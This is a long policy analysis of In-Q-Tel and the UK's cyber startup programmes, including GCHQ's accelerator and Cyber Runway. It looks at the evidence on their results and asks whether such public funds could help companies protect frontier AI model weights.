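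If the pilot succeeds, the CIA buys the product under a new contract, sometimes without inviting other bids. In-Q-Tel measures its success by "pilots and adoptions", meaning how often agencies test a product and how often they then put it into regular use. Yannuzzi expected that getting the CIA's own departments to accept new products would be the venture's most important test and probably its hardest. He wanted each project to have a "product champion" inside the agency from the start.

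AI developers have no formal role in this process. They can buy the finished product, but the process starts from what agency staff need, and the development money pays for changes that agencies want. If an AI company needed the laptop program adapted to protect a cluster of chips, In-Q-Tel would have a reason to pay for that work only if one of its government partners had the same problem. Some partners probably will, because agencies that run powerful AI models on their own networks also have to protect the models' weights.

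### A map and a balloon

Keyhole made software that let people view the Earth in three dimensions. In-Q-Tel invested in the company in 2003, intending the software for the National Imagery and Mapping Agency. According to IQT's *our milestones*, the agency and the Pentagon were using the software to support troops in Iraq within two weeks of adopting it. Google then bought Keyhole and launched a commercial version of the software as Google Earth in 2005.

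This is close to the ideal outcome for In-Q-Tel, because the agency quickly got a useful tool and the company found an enormous commercial market. But that speed would be hard to repeat with a security product. An analyst can see within minutes whether a map is helpful, while a program that controls every researcher's access to a model's weights needs much longer tests, because a fault could halt research or give an attacker a new way in.

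Altaeros made a tethered balloon that carried a communications antenna and could launch and fly by itself. Such balloons usually need a crew day and night to watch the weather and keep them in the air. A US agency that In-Q-Tel will not name was spending several million dollars on a less capable system and became interested in the balloon. Agency staff went to a demonstration at an old mining site five hours from Boston, but the balloon ripped apart after it went up.

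The deal could easily have ended there, but the agency suggested that Altaeros stop trying to make everything itself and buy stronger fabric from one of the two suppliers the US military already used. Altaeros did so, and the new balloon worked.

Zheng told this story to German, so it is the investor's account, and Altaeros might have found better fabric without help. It is still a believable example of what an agency can offer a startup besides money. The advice cost almost nothing, and the agency could give it because it knew the field. An agency that breaks into foreign networks could give similarly valuable advice to a company that makes software for protecting AI models.

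The main difference is that everyone could see the balloon fail, whereas faulty encryption looks like sound encryption until somebody breaks it, and a competent spy will not announce having done so. A pilot with ordinary users would show that a security product is convenient and does not crash. The agency would have to attack the product itself to find out whether it stops a state attacker, and then tell the company the results. It might prefer to keep them secret if its foreign targets used the same product.

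### Money, partners and offices

In-Q-Tel had a budget of about $28 million in its first year and about ten employees in early 2000. It now gets around $100 million a year of public money to invest, and German found in its tax records that it holds about $1 billion in assets. In-Q-Tel does not publish its total investment, but German estimated from 25 years of tax filings that it has invested at least $1.8 billion in more than 800 companies, an average of a little over $2 million each. The estimate is rough, partly because some holdings are secret.

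The CIA originally hoped In-Q-Tel would gradually depend less on CIA money. In-Q-Tel keeps the returns on its investments for its own purposes, as Smith noted, but it now receives several times as much public money each year as it did at the start.

In-Q-Tel's public funding is large for a seed investor but very small for protecting frontier AI. RAND assumed that a top-priority state operation might cost up to $1 billion, which is ten years of that funding. In-Q-Tel also divides its money among many fields, from batteries to satellites, and made about 60 investments a year between 2020 and early 2025.

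IQT's *our mission* reports that In-Q-Tel has transferred about 500 technologies to government. This figure is self-reported and does not show how many of them the agencies still use.

In-Q-Tel has also taken on more agencies, including the mapping agency in 2001, the FBI in 2004 and the NSA in 2009. In-Q-Tel now has more than a dozen American partners and works for the British and Australian intelligence services too. The NSA is probably the most relevant partner for AI security, because it knows how states break into computers and is responsible for protecting the most sensitive American ones.

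In-Q-Tel opened offices in London in 2018, Sydney in 2019, and Singapore and Munich in 2023. It has three more in the United States. The foreign offices help it find companies that it would miss from Virginia or California. It invests in many countries but has never invested in a Chinese or Russian company. A British startup can therefore receive money from American intelligence agencies as well as its own government. Whether an AI developer welcomes this may depend on which government it trusts.

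### A closer link to the Pentagon

In-Q-Tel has worked with the military for years, but mostly with one part of it at a time. In 2015 the Defense Department announced a one-year pilot to invest a small amount in cybersecurity companies through In-Q-Tel (Fortune, 2015). US Cyber Command became a partner in 2019 and the Space Force in 2024. The army's weapons development centre joined under its own agreement (U.S. Army, *Armaments Center partners with IQT to boost national security innovation*).

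In October 2026 the Pentagon announced an agreement between its Critical Technologies office, the CIA and In-Q-Tel. The agreement covers six areas: applied AI, biomanufacturing, logistics in contested areas, quantum and battlefield information technology, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and hypersonic weapons. In-Q-Tel will look for companies in all six and examine their technology. The Pentagon will find military units willing to sponsor the products and work out how to bring them into use. Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026) reports these details and a plan to start joint pilots within weeks.

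The agreement gives the Pentagon's central research organisation direct access to In-Q-Tel's scouting and its portfolio of young companies. A startup may now find a military customer more easily, because somebody at the Pentagon has the job of looking for one on its behalf. The Pentagon will judge the first 12 months by whether working prototypes move from the laboratory to field evaluations with military commands. These evaluations count as pilots in In-Q-Tel's terms, so the agreement could meet its first target without the Pentagon adopting any product.

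It probably also draws In-Q-Tel further towards battlefield technology. In May, Bowsher had already told Axios that In-Q-Tel would make fewer and larger investments, in fields such as autonomous machines, military logistics and critical infrastructure (*In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage*, 2026). About a dozen of its roughly 180 staff lost their jobs or left as a result.

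Protecting AI models is not one of the Pentagon's six areas, although it could fit under applied AI, and AI data centres could count as critical infrastructure. A startup that guards model weights will have to compete with drone makers for In-Q-Tel's attention. If it succeeds, larger investments would help, because the hardware that RAND and the SL5 Task Force want is expensive to develop and $3 million would cover little of the cost.

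### Investments in AI computing and security

In-Q-Tel has invested in several companies that supply AI developers or protect computers. Databricks (2016) announced an In-Q-Tel investment to adapt its cloud software, which processes large amounts of data, to intelligence agencies' requirements. More than 20,000 organisations now use Databricks to manage data and build AI applications. Enveil, which protects data while a program is working on it, also announced an In-Q-Tel investment to adapt its product to the agencies' security needs (*Enveil announces strategic investment and partnership with In-Q-Tel*, Intelligence Community News).

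The other companies in the table come from In-Q-Tel's lists of new holdings. IQT (2025) covers early 2025 and IQT (2026) covers spring 2026. IQT's *Quarterly Recap Blog* (2025) covers the first months of 2026, despite its title. The last column is a judgement based on what each company sells.

| Company | Product | Whose need it mainly meets |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Cloud software for processing and analysing data | Agencies that analyse large amounts of intelligence |
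| Enveil | Protection for data in use | Agencies that work with sensitive data |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips for rent, to train and run AI models | AI developers that need computing power |
| Edera | Software that isolates programs from one another, including AI programs | Both, to contain an intruder |
| Eridu | Networking chips for AI data centres | AI developers that need faster connections |
| Prometheus Hyperscale | Liquid-cooled data centres | AI developers that need sites and power |
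| Mueon | Compact units that combine computing, memory, power and cooling | AI developers that need denser data centres |
| Sygaldry | AI servers that use quantum processors | AI developers, if the technology works |
| EdgeCortix | Low-power chips that run AI inside devices | Agencies that use drones and sensors |
| Cylake | A security platform that works without a public cloud | Agencies with closed networks, and perhaps AI developers |
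| Armadin | AI agents that search a customer's systems for exploitable weaknesses | Both, to test their defences |

Most of the companies that serve AI developers sell them computing capacity. Lambda, Eridu, Prometheus Hyperscale and Mueon could help a developer train a larger model or serve more customers, but none of their products is mainly a defence against theft. The investments still make sense for the agencies, which want to run AI too, and a stake in Eridu lets In-Q-Tel see early where data centre hardware is going.

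Edera is the most direct match for a developer's security needs, because AI companies often run many programs on the same machines. But its software does little against an engineer who has permission to read the weights.

Many security products depend on a cloud service, so Cylake could suit a developer that has cut its most valuable models off from the internet, as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires. Armadin would be useful earlier, when a developer still has ordinary weaknesses to find and fix. In-Q-Tel has also invested in Dreadnode, which works on offensive security and AI model testing.

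None of the companies in the table makes a data diode, a hardware limit on outgoing data or a tamper-proof module for storing weights. But In-Q-Tel has made more than 75 microelectronics deals in nearly two decades, so it could probably find companies to build such hardware if one of its partner agencies asked.

Dakota, which sells data on investors, also lists the AI chip makers Cerebras and Groq among In-Q-Tel's holdings, but these are less certain. When Cerebras (2025) announced that it had raised $1.1 billion, it named eight new and existing investors. In-Q-Tel was not among them, though an old, small stake could easily go unmentioned. Dakota's entry for Groq describes how well Groq's chips suit national security but gives no date or purpose for an investment.

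Dakota's list also includes Fortanix, a confidential computing company, but describes a partnership rather than a particular investment. In October 2025 Fortanix announced a system built with Nvidia to protect AI models and data on a customer's own premises. The system checks that the hardware and software are genuine before a secure device releases the decryption key. Someone who copied the encrypted weights from storage could not read them. If In-Q-Tel does own part of Fortanix, that investment is closer to what AI developers need than any in the table.

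## What evaluations of In-Q-Tel found

There is fairly good evidence that In-Q-Tel finds new suppliers for the government, but much less evidence that agencies then use what those suppliers make. By the summer of 2001, when In-Q-Tel was two years old, it had already been reviewed three times. Congress wanted a fourth review, and the CIA chose Business Executives for National Security (BENS), a non-profit group of business leaders, to do it. Researchers later questioned the companies In-Q-Tel had funded, and journalists looked into its board.

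### Three pilots in two years

A panel of 30 members, many of them from venture capital firms and investment banks, wrote BENS's *Report of the Independent Panel on the Central Intelligence Agency In-Q-Tel Venture* (2001). Many members were sceptical at first. Osama's *Washington Goes to Sand Hill Road* (2008), a paper for the Wilson Center, a research institute, quotes their early doubts about why the government should compete with private investors and whether the arrangement could be legal.

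The panel approved of In-Q-Tel, concluding that its potential advantage to the CIA outweighed the risk. According to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up*, In-Q-Tel had reviewed 750 business plans and backed almost two dozen companies, and three products had reached the pilot stage. The panel considered this a good start by private-sector standards.

In-Q-Tel had received about $81 million by then, or $27 million for each pilot. That figure probably makes the fund look worse than it was, since most of its investments were too recent to have produced anything. The first product the CIA adopted was a laptop program for briefing the president, which replaced large binders of pasted-up pages. Intelligence officers first used it to brief George W. Bush before he took office. It sounds like a real improvement, but one successful product is too little evidence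 to judge the fund.

The panel criticized the CIA more than In-Q-Tel. The agency had given In-Q-Tel a list of problems without first working out its own overall information technology needs. Its analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from their colleagues, and some offices resented losing part of their budgets to it. A new program had to go through 130 procedural steps before anyone could use it. The first CIA employees in the liaison office did not expect the job to help their careers, according to John Reinert's *In-Q-Tel*, a critical 2013 law-review article.

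A public fund for AI security could run into these problems at both the agency and the AI companies, because each would have to decide what it needs and then change its systems to fit the product.

BENS also criticised how the CIA measured In-Q-Tel's performance. The CIA and In-Q-Tel had tried two sets of measures since 1999, and neither had kept up as In-Q-Tel changed. The panel suggested judging In-Q-Tel by how much it sped up the adoption of new technology and by its progress towards covering its own costs. Both measures are sensible for a technology investor, but a fund could do well on both even if its products were easy for spies to break into.

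The panel's verdict was favourable, but its chairman, Lawrence Meador, thought it would take another two or three years before anyone could assess the investments. Route Fifty's *Give In-Q-Tel more time, review panel says* (2001) also reported that it was too early for a final judgement. The panel recommended a full assessment in July 2004, when In-Q-Tel's first charter ran out. The CIA renewed the charter without one, and Reinert found that there had still been no full independent assessment by 2013.

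### Finding new suppliers

The next evaluation, *Government Venture Capital* (Belko, 2004), was a master's thesis by an Air Force captain. Belko asked whether In-Q-Tel had brought together companies and intelligence agencies that would not otherwise have met, and which parts of its help the companies valued. He wrote to all 21 companies on In-Q-Tel's public list and interviewed executives from 13 of them by telephone, for 25 minutes to an hour.

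The sample probably makes In-Q-Tel look better than it was. In-Q-Tel supplied the list of contacts, which left out eight companies whose funding was not public and three that had gone out of business. Belko heard from 13 of 32 companies, none of which had failed. Belko also viewed In-Q-Tel favorably, describing its work in the acknowledgements as extremely important to the nation.

Four of the 13 companies had not seriously pursued government customers before they dealt with In-Q-Tel. Another four were interested but either had not yet made a sale or had serious worries about selling to the government, such as losing control of their inventions. The other five already knew the government market and were comfortable selling to it. In-Q-Tel can therefore claim to have opened the market to eight companies at most. Two of the remaining five already had contracts with an intelligence agency, which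 had sent them to In-Q-Tel to discuss paying for improvements to their products.

Ten of the 13 companies valued In-Q-Tel's introductions and access to customers. Nine valued its money, and nine valued the credibility that came with its approval. One had been within weeks of shutting down when the money arrived. Another had already raised several million dollars elsewhere and would have accepted as little as $75,000 to have In-Q-Tel as a backer. Twelve said their prospects had improved and gave In-Q-Tel at least some of the credit. Belko kept the companies anonymous, which made it easier for executives to be frank, but those who depend on an investor for introductions still have a reason to speak well of it.

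A larger survey followed in 2009, reported in Mara's 2011 paper for the US National Defense University, *Maximizing the Returns of Government Venture Capital Programs*. Mara sent questionnaires to about 100 companies funded by In-Q-Tel or by OnPoint, a similar fund for the Army, and 39 of In-Q-Tel's companies replied. Of these, about 26 per cent thought they had been highly or extremely likely to sell to the government before they met In-Q-Tel, and 79 per cent thought they were afterwards.

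People don't remember their past expectations well, so public contract records are better evidence than interviews. Mara found that at least 62 of the 103 companies in In-Q-Tel's portfolio (60 per cent) had never had a federal contract or a small-business research grant before In-Q-Tel invested. That is about the same share as the eight out of 13 in Belko's interviews. Some of these companies would have worked with the government anyway, but it's hard to believe that all of them would have.

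### From delivery to regular use

About a quarter of the companies that In-Q-Tel and OnPoint backed later won government contracts, according to Mara. The true share may be higher, because public records can miss secret contracts. Still, a quarter is far below the 79 per cent of In-Q-Tel's companies that thought they were likely to make a sale.

In-Q-Tel's own figures are little help in judging how many of its products agencies use, because an agency may be using only a few of those it received. In-Q-Tel reported more than 100 "technology transition events", but Mara points out that these included prototypes and field trials that might never lead to a purchase. Osama gives a higher count for August 2006, more than 130 technology solutions delivered, so the two figures presumably use different definitions.

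The companies told Mara that adoption was so difficult because, without security clearances, they often could not talk to the people who would use their products. They and their private investors also knew very little about how the government buys things. Large corporations with their own venture funds had similar trouble adopting startups' products, even without secrecy, because managers distrusted technology from outside and did not want to risk their projects on it. Several of these corporations found it easiest to buy the startup outright, which a government can't do.

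AI companies may find some of this easier. An engineer who guards model weights can meet a startup's founders without waiting for anyone's clearance, and the AI company can buy the startup if its product works. But the purchase could leave competing AI companies without the product, in which case public money would have helped protect only one developer.

Mara also recommended that agencies lend project managers to the fund for two or three years, so that the managers return knowing the products and wanting to use them. That would probably work for AI companies too, if they could spare the staff.

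OnPoint shows that a public fund can produce a measurable benefit. One of its companies made an indicator that shows how much charge is left in a standard Army battery, reportedly saving the Army more than $281 million. The value of preventing a break-in is much harder to measure.

Osama found little or no evidence that the CIA's, the Army's and NASA's venture funds had produced benefits, despite having worked on the RAND team that helped create the Army's fund. The White House moved to end NASA's fund in early 2007, about three months after it began operating. The White House budget director argued that the government should not invest in venture capital. Osama objected that nobody had properly analysed whether the funds worked before making that decision.

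NASA's short-lived fund wrote reports on 90 promising technologies. Private investors eventually financed 30 of them, and NASA decided to invest in one. There seems to have been plenty of private money for the kind of company such a fund looks for.

### How much private money In-Q-Tel adds

In-Q-Tel has said that for every dollar it puts into a company, private investors usually put in about $40 more. German reported this figure in 2025 but did not explain how In-Q-Tel calculated it. If In-Q-Tel's investments caused the private ones, its $100 million a year would bring $4 billion of private money into national security technology.

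Estimates of how much other investors add to In-Q-Tel's spending have grown a great deal. In 2001 a BENS executive estimated that each dollar produced $2.15 of value, because other investors were helping to pay for the technology. Around 2002 In-Q-Tel estimated that other investors put in between 2 and 20 times as much as it did, a figure Belko repeats. In 2012 the CIA's director spoke of $9 for each dollar, according to Reinert, and The Wall Street Journal's *CIA's Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in Shadows* (2016) gave In-Q-Tel's figure as $15. In-Q-Tel may have become more influential, but private funding rounds for defence startups have also become much bigger.

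Suppose that In-Q-Tel puts $2 million into a company and private investors put in $80 million. The ratio is 80 divided by 2, or 40. In-Q-Tel's additionality may be much smaller than that. If G is the public money, P the private money and P₀ the private money that would have come anyway, then

added private money per public dollar = (P − P₀) / G.

If private investors would have put in $77 million anyway, In-Q-Tel brought in only $3 million more, or $1.50 for each dollar it invested. The ratio of 40 still correctly compares private investment with In-Q-Tel's, but it doesn't measure how much of that private investment In-Q-Tel caused. The table gives the results for other assumptions.

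| Private money that would have come anyway | Private money In-Q-Tel added | Added per public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80 million | $40 |
| $40 million | $40 million | $20 |
| $77 million | $3 million | $1.50 |
| $80 million | None | $0 |
| $82 million | Minus $2 million | Minus $1 |

In the last row, private investors would have filled the whole round, but In-Q-Tel supplied $2 million of it instead. The company therefore has as much money as it would have had without In-Q-Tel.

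The ratio also rises when In-Q-Tel invests less. If it had invested $1 million alongside the same $80 million, it could have claimed $80 for each dollar. A fund could get an impressive ratio by buying tiny stakes in the most popular companies, even though those companies need its help least.

The best evidence on what would have happened without In-Q-Tel comes from Mara's survey, in which 59 per cent of companies said they would very likely have found enough money anyway. If they were right, if the other companies would have raised nothing, and if the private money was spread evenly across all the companies, then 41 per cent of the $40, or about $16, would not have been invested without In-Q-Tel. This estimate is almost certainly too high, since a company that is unsure of raising enough money would usually still raise some. Mara believes that the private investment would almost certainly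 have come without any government fund.

Some investors do follow In-Q-Tel. General Catalyst, a large venture capital firm, has several times noticed In-Q-Tel's early choices and invested in the same companies. One of its managing directors told German that In-Q-Tel's technical examination was worth going through for the stamp of approval. A technology chief whom Belko interviewed also found it easier to get meetings with investors afterwards. But In-Q-Tel sometimes follows private investors. It took no interest in another company Belko studied until a leading Silicon Valley firm had invested.

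Each dollar that In-Q-Tel invests probably attracts some private money but far less than $40. No study discussed here narrows that range by comparing In-Q-Tel's companies with similar ones it did not fund. Mara cites such a comparison for Canada, where companies with government venture money were less innovative than privately funded ones and less likely to go public. However, the Canadian funds invest quite differently from In-Q-Tel.

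In-Q-Tel's development contracts may be more valuable to companies than its share purchases. In Mara's survey, 65 per cent of companies said the contracts were highly or extremely important for developing their technology, while about a third said so of the share purchases. More than half ranked the share purchases as the least valuable thing they got from In-Q-Tel. A few said In-Q-Tel had insisted on buying shares although they had little interest in selling.

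For AI security, a low ratio might be a good sign, because defences against states attract few private investors. If In-Q-Tel funded a company making tamper-proof storage for model weights and attracted only $2 of private money for each dollar it invested, nearly all of that $2 might be money the company would not otherwise have raised. The ratio would still rank the company far below a popular drone maker that attracted $40 per dollar.

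### Trustees, staff and secret holdings

A 2016 Wall Street Journal investigation found that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's trustees had a financial connection with a company it had funded. In-Q-Tel had invested in such companies at least 17 times, and in three cases a trustee sat on the company's board. Many of the other connections were indirect, such as a trustee working for a venture capital firm that already owned part of the company.

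The most awkward case was Forterra, a virtual reality company that needed money and had few commercial customers. Charles Boyd, a retired general, joined the boards of both Forterra and In-Q-Tel in 2006 and recommended that In-Q-Tel invest, which it did the following year. Forterra developed some tools for the military and won government contracts, but it closed in 2010 and its investors lost heavily. Boyd took no part in the investment decision and received only $5,000 from Forterra, as it was closing. The case is therefore better evidence of a poor investment than of a trustee profiting from his position.

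Cleversafe, a data storage company, made far more money. The venture capital firm of another trustee, Peter Barris, already owned part of it when In-Q-Tel invested in 2010. Barris's firm later raised its stake to 25 per cent, and he joined Cleversafe's board. The company was worth $1.3 billion when its owners sold it in 2015. Barris told the newspaper that he had neither recommended In-Q-Tel's investment nor voted on it, and that In-Q-Tel had arguably gained more from his firm than his firm had from In-Q-Tel.

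In-Q-Tel says in its defence that it cannot find good technology without people who know the industry, and that such people have investments. Trustees must tell In-Q-Tel and the CIA about their interests and stay out of related decisions. In-Q-Tel also told the newspaper that it had funded only one company, Forterra, on the recommendation of a trustee who sat on the company's board. This defence is partly reasonable. Ronald Gilson, a law professor, told the newspaper that trustees without any commercial ties would not be much use. But investors in private funds have agreed to the funds' rules, while taxpayers cannot choose In-Q-Tel's trustees or see all of its investments.

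The conflict of interest closest to AI security involved Christopher Darby, In-Q-Tel's chief executive at the time, who also chaired the cybersecurity company Endgame. The CIA had approved the arrangement, In-Q-Tel did not invest in Endgame, and Darby stayed out of decisions about Endgame's competitors. But a competitor that wanted In-Q-Tel's money still had to explain its technology to an organisation run by Endgame's chairman, which may have deterred some founders from applying.

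In-Q-Tel's staff also invest in the companies it backs. Reinert describes a compulsory scheme, first reported in 2005, that put between 20 and 40 per cent of each employee's salary into a fund that invested one dollar for every three from In-Q-Tel. Employees who can lose their own money will look harder at whether a company will survive. But they also have a reason to prefer a company that will sell for a high price over one that makes something useful for a few agencies. That preference could particularly hurt defences against state attackers.

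Steve Bowsher, who now runs In-Q-Tel, told German that profit is welcome but not the main goal. Critics have objected to the chief executive's pay of about $2 million. Sue Gordon, who helped set up In-Q-Tel, replied that the head of a large defence contractor earns far more, and complained that critics ignore what exists because of In-Q-Tel. Her reply would be more convincing if outsiders could see more of what In-Q-Tel has produced.

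By 2016, In-Q-Tel had made roughly 325 investments, more than 100 of which it had not announced. Some were secret for national security reasons, and others because the startup didn't want its link to the CIA known. The newspaper's list, which the document-archiving website The Memory Hole 2 has kept, names only 234 companies. Outsiders could not check the rest, so 17 is a minimum for the number of investments with links to trustees.

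The newspaper also found that In-Q-Tel checks almost all of its investment decisions with the CIA. That fits badly with the original idea that the CIA would judge the results and leave individual deals alone.

In-Q-Tel does not announce all of its investments, so an AI company cannot look up whether In-Q-Tel has funded a supplier. The company would have to ask the supplier and require it by contract to disclose its investors. A supplier bound to secrecy might refuse to sign, but the refusal would at least be a useful warning.

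### The case against buying shares

Reinert accepts that the CIA should work with private companies but argues that it should not have a venture fund. Reinert does not object on legal grounds. American intelligence services have had unusual freedom to spend money since 1775, when the revolutionary Congress set up a committee for secret correspondence, and In-Q-Tel fits within that tradition.

Reinert argued in part that the CIA is badly placed to succeed in a difficult business. In-Q-Tel paid its chief executive $965,023 in 2010, while a managing partner at a successful Silicon Valley firm might make between $1 million and $5 million before bonuses. In-Q-Tel's first chief executive left in 2006, and the successor stayed only four months. Reinert also worried about the CIA office that has to bring products into the agency, because its staff earned much less than the In-Q-Tel employees they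 worked with.

Reinert's main concern is that In-Q-Tel could cause trouble abroad. In 2006 it invested in a data management company whose software tracked patients' records in Canadian hospitals. The government of Ontario investigated whether the CIA could read the records and found that it could not. In 2013 South Korean politicians questioned the loyalty of a ministerial nominee who had been a director of In-Q-Tel. Neither affair did much damage, but Reinert expects that others could.

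The article proposes that In-Q-Tel stop buying shares and spend its money only on licences and development contracts. It also recommends removing the CIA's observer from In-Q-Tel's board and commissioning another independent review. Mara's survey supports the first proposal, since companies valued the contracts more than the share purchases.

In-Q-Tel's main argument for owning shares is that an investor learns what is happening inside a company. One of its directors said in 2004 that customers are often the last to find out when something is going wrong. A development contract could also require regular reports, but a company in trouble may find it easier to mislead a customer than an observer in its board meetings.

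Giving up shares would probably do little to reassure foreign governments. Ontario worried about the CIA's access to medical records, and a CIA contract to modify the software would have been at least as alarming as a small shareholding. An AI company with customers in Europe or Asia could face similar questions about a security supplier, whether the agency had bought shares in the supplier or given it a contract. The company could answer them better if independent experts could inspect the supplier's code.

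### Measuring security

None of these evaluations tested whether a product made anyone's computers harder to break into. In-Q-Tel or one of its partner agencies may have run such tests in secret, but AI companies cannot use those results to choose a supplier.

A researcher with the right clearance should be able to learn more about what In-Q-Tel's money achieves by comparing the companies it funded with the many it nearly chose, which it has files on. The comparison would show how many in each group survived, raised money and sold products to an agency. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), which examines the Pentagon's awards to small businesses, identified 5,919 firms for its statistical work. In-Q-Tel has funded far fewer, but probably still enough to detect a large effect.

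Measuring security itself requires attacking the products. An agency could build two copies of the same system, install the product on one, and have equally skilled teams attack both with the same budget and time limit. If the teams took three days to copy a dummy file of model weights from the unprotected system and four days from the protected one, the product would hardly be worth buying. If the protected system took six months instead, that result would matter to an AI company. The agency could publish the times without revealing how the teams got in.

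## GCHQ's startup accelerator and the evaluated UK cyber programmes

GCHQ worked with startups much more cheaply than In-Q-Tel did. From 2017 it ran an accelerator in Cheltenham, the English town where GCHQ has its headquarters. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive part, led the programme and later renamed it NCSC For Startups. More than 70 companies completed the programme before it closed.

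Britain's technology ministry pays for separate programmes that help cyber security companies grow. Consultants have evaluated two of them, Cyber Runway and CyberASAP, in detail. Their evaluations are probably the best public evidence of what an accelerator does for a British security startup.

### What the startups and GCHQ got

CounterCraft, which graduated in the accelerator's first group in March 2017, builds decoy systems that look like a way into a customer's network and watches whoever tries to use them. An AI developer could do the same with a fake weight file placed where only an intruder would look. In the NCSC's 2024 guidebook to the programme, co-founder Dan Brett says that neither founder came from the intelligence world and that the accelerator taught them what agencies need. The founders had expected to work mostly for private companies, but about half of the company's work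 is now for public bodies, and its partners include NATO and the US Defense Department.

Intruder, which makes a scanner that looks for weaknesses in a company's systems, joined in October 2017 with two staff and 12 paying clients. Its founder, Chris Wallis, saved money by taking a coach to Cheltenham and sleeping in a friend's shed. He used much of the programme's funding to hire a chief technology officer, whom he says he could not have afforded otherwise. By 2024 Intruder had 31 staff and more than 2,500 clients.

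The NCSC had also influenced what Intruder sold by choosing protecting small businesses as the theme for that round. Wallis says he might not have focused on them otherwise. Choosing a theme is an inexpensive and useful way for an agency to influence what startups work on. If the theme had been protecting very valuable files from foreign states, some founders would presumably have worked on that instead.

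The advice also changed products. CyberFish, which helps companies rehearse for a cyber attack, joined the accelerator with an exercise that its staff ran by hand and left with an online version. It later hired the accelerator's former mentor-in-residence as its chief technology officer.

In return, GCHQ got an early look at dozens of companies and a say in which problems they worked on. It also heard from people outside the closed world of intelligence, which the NCSC thought it needed to keep up with attacks by foreign states. GCHQ did not automatically get a product it could use, whereas In-Q-Tel's development contracts give agencies a licence. The NCSC says the accelerator helped startups "develop, adapt and pilot" their products, but its headline results do not include the number of pilots or the number of products agencies later bought.

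Plexal, which runs innovation programmes for government, delivered NCSC For Startups in the programme's later years. Plexal's *NCSC for Startups* confirms that the programme has ended but gives no date or reason. Plexal still brings together graduates of the programme, including RevEng.AI, whose product looks for flaws in other companies' software.

### The £526 million

According to the guidebook, graduates had raised over £526 million and created more than 1,700 jobs. Plexal reports the same sum for more than 75 companies, while an archived NCSC page reports more than £550 million for "over 70" companies. The sources probably counted at different times. None of the three makes clear whether the total includes money that companies raised before they joined, which matters more than the differences between the figures.

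The 70 companies raised £526 million, an average of £7.5 million each, but this average is a poor guide to what a typical graduate raised. Intruder had raised £1.2 million in seed investment since graduating, while Trust Stamp, which verifies people's identities, had raised over $30 million. If, for example, three very successful companies raised £400 million of the total, the other 67 would have raised £126 million, an average of £1.9 million each, and half of them might have raised nothing. A median, or a list of the amounts each company raised, would be much more informative.

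Timing also affects the total. Investors put just over £1 billion into British cyber security companies in 2021 but only £206 million in 2024. A company that left the accelerator in 2020 could therefore seek money in a much stronger market than one that left in 2023, regardless of the quality of the NCSC's advice.

The jobs figure has similar problems. Some of the 1,700 jobs are probably abroad, since CounterCraft has its headquarters in Spain and Trust Stamp has staff in Malta, Poland and Rwanda.

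At an earlier count, four of 63 companies had closed, a low rate for young technology companies. But the newest graduates had not had much time to fail, and a company counts as open even if it has two employees and no customers.

### The technology ministry's programmes

GCHQ's accelerator is easy to confuse with the ministry's programmes, partly because Plexal has worked on all of them. The ministry is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which took over this work from the culture ministry in 2023.

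LORCA, the London Office for Rapid Cybersecurity Advancement, opened in 2018 for companies that already had a product. The ministry gave it £13.5 million and wanted it to help 72 companies raise £40 million and create up to 2,000 jobs. Cyber Runway began in 2021 and replaced three smaller programmes for companies at different stages. CyberASAP, the Cyber Security Academic Startup Accelerator Programme, began as a pilot in 2017 and helps university researchers turn their work into products.

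| Programme | Who led it | Whom it helps or helped | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's accelerator, later NCSC For Startups | GCHQ, through the NCSC | Startups working on problems the NCSC chose | GCHQ's technical experts, contacts and some funding |
| LORCA | Technology ministry | Companies ready to expand | Business advice and introductions to customers |
| Cyber Runway | Technology ministry | Anyone from a founder with an idea to an established exporter | Coaching, workshops and networking |
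| CyberASAP | Technology ministry, through the agency Innovate UK | University researchers | Grants, business training and a demonstration day for investors |

The ministry's main aim is economic growth. A company that sells password training to schools may serve that aim as well as one that can stop a foreign intelligence service, and possibly better, because it has more potential customers.

### Cyber Runway

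KPMG studied the programme's first four years for the ministry. KPMG's *Evaluation of the Cyber Runway Programme* (2025) reports 311 participants, some of whom took part more than once, and ministry spending of about £3.6 million in 2025 prices. That is roughly £11,500 per participant. People with only an idea attended a three-day bootcamp, more advanced companies took six-month courses in groups of about 20, and six promising founders a year got extra support.

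In KPMG's survey, 82 per cent of participants were satisfied with the content and delivery, and 86 per cent would recommend the programme. About 62 per cent said it had helped them a great deal in meeting other founders, but only 21 per cent said the same about meeting investors.

Many of the complaints were about organisation. Plexal added or moved sessions at short notice, participants had to queue for mentors, and some still did not know which course suited them after starting one. Plexal gave rejected applicants feedback only if they asked, partly to find out who was keen. One applicant told KPMG they had asked several times and never received any.

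The ministry's targets were not much use for judging results, because most concerned attendance, satisfaction, and the participants' region, sex and ethnicity. One target covered the contacts participants made and the investment that followed, but Plexal's records usually lacked the figure.

The ministry already knew about this problem. The UK government's *Evaluation of the Cyber Runway programme* (2023), by the consultancy RSM, had recommended targets for investment, revenue, productivity, skills and confidence. RSM received only 26 replies from participants in the programme's first year, a response rate of 24 per cent. It received five from rejected applicants, which was too few to report. The evaluation also recommended collecting everyone's contact details so that later evaluators could follow them up.

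KPMG did only a little better, with 87 replies from participants but only 13 from rejected applicants. Some questions got answers from just eight of those 13. KPMG reports that 63 per cent of rejected applicants wanted more detailed feedback, which is five of the eight who answered.

KPMG tried several ways of estimating how many jobs the programme had created, and they gave very different answers.

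| Method | Extra jobs per company |
|---|---|
| Participants' own estimates at the end of the 2022/23 programme | 0.2 |
| Participants' later estimates, minus jobs probably taken from competitors | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Survey comparison with rejected applicants | 1.7 |
| Participants' later estimates, with nothing taken off | 1.9 |
| Company records for 2022/23, compared with rejected applicants | 2.9 |

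Part of the variation is reasonable, because a company may hire a year or two after the course ends. The estimate from company records has the advantage of not depending on memory or on who answered a survey. Participants in that year grew from an average of 2.4 employees to 5.4, while rejected applicants grew from 1.2 to 1.3.

However, the participants' companies were twice as large to begin with. Plexal had also chosen them partly because they seemed innovative, sustainable and able to carry out their plans, so they would probably have grown faster even without help. KPMG acknowledges this. The same problem affects its finding that 80 per cent of participants' companies were still active, compared with 64 per cent of rejected applicants' companies.

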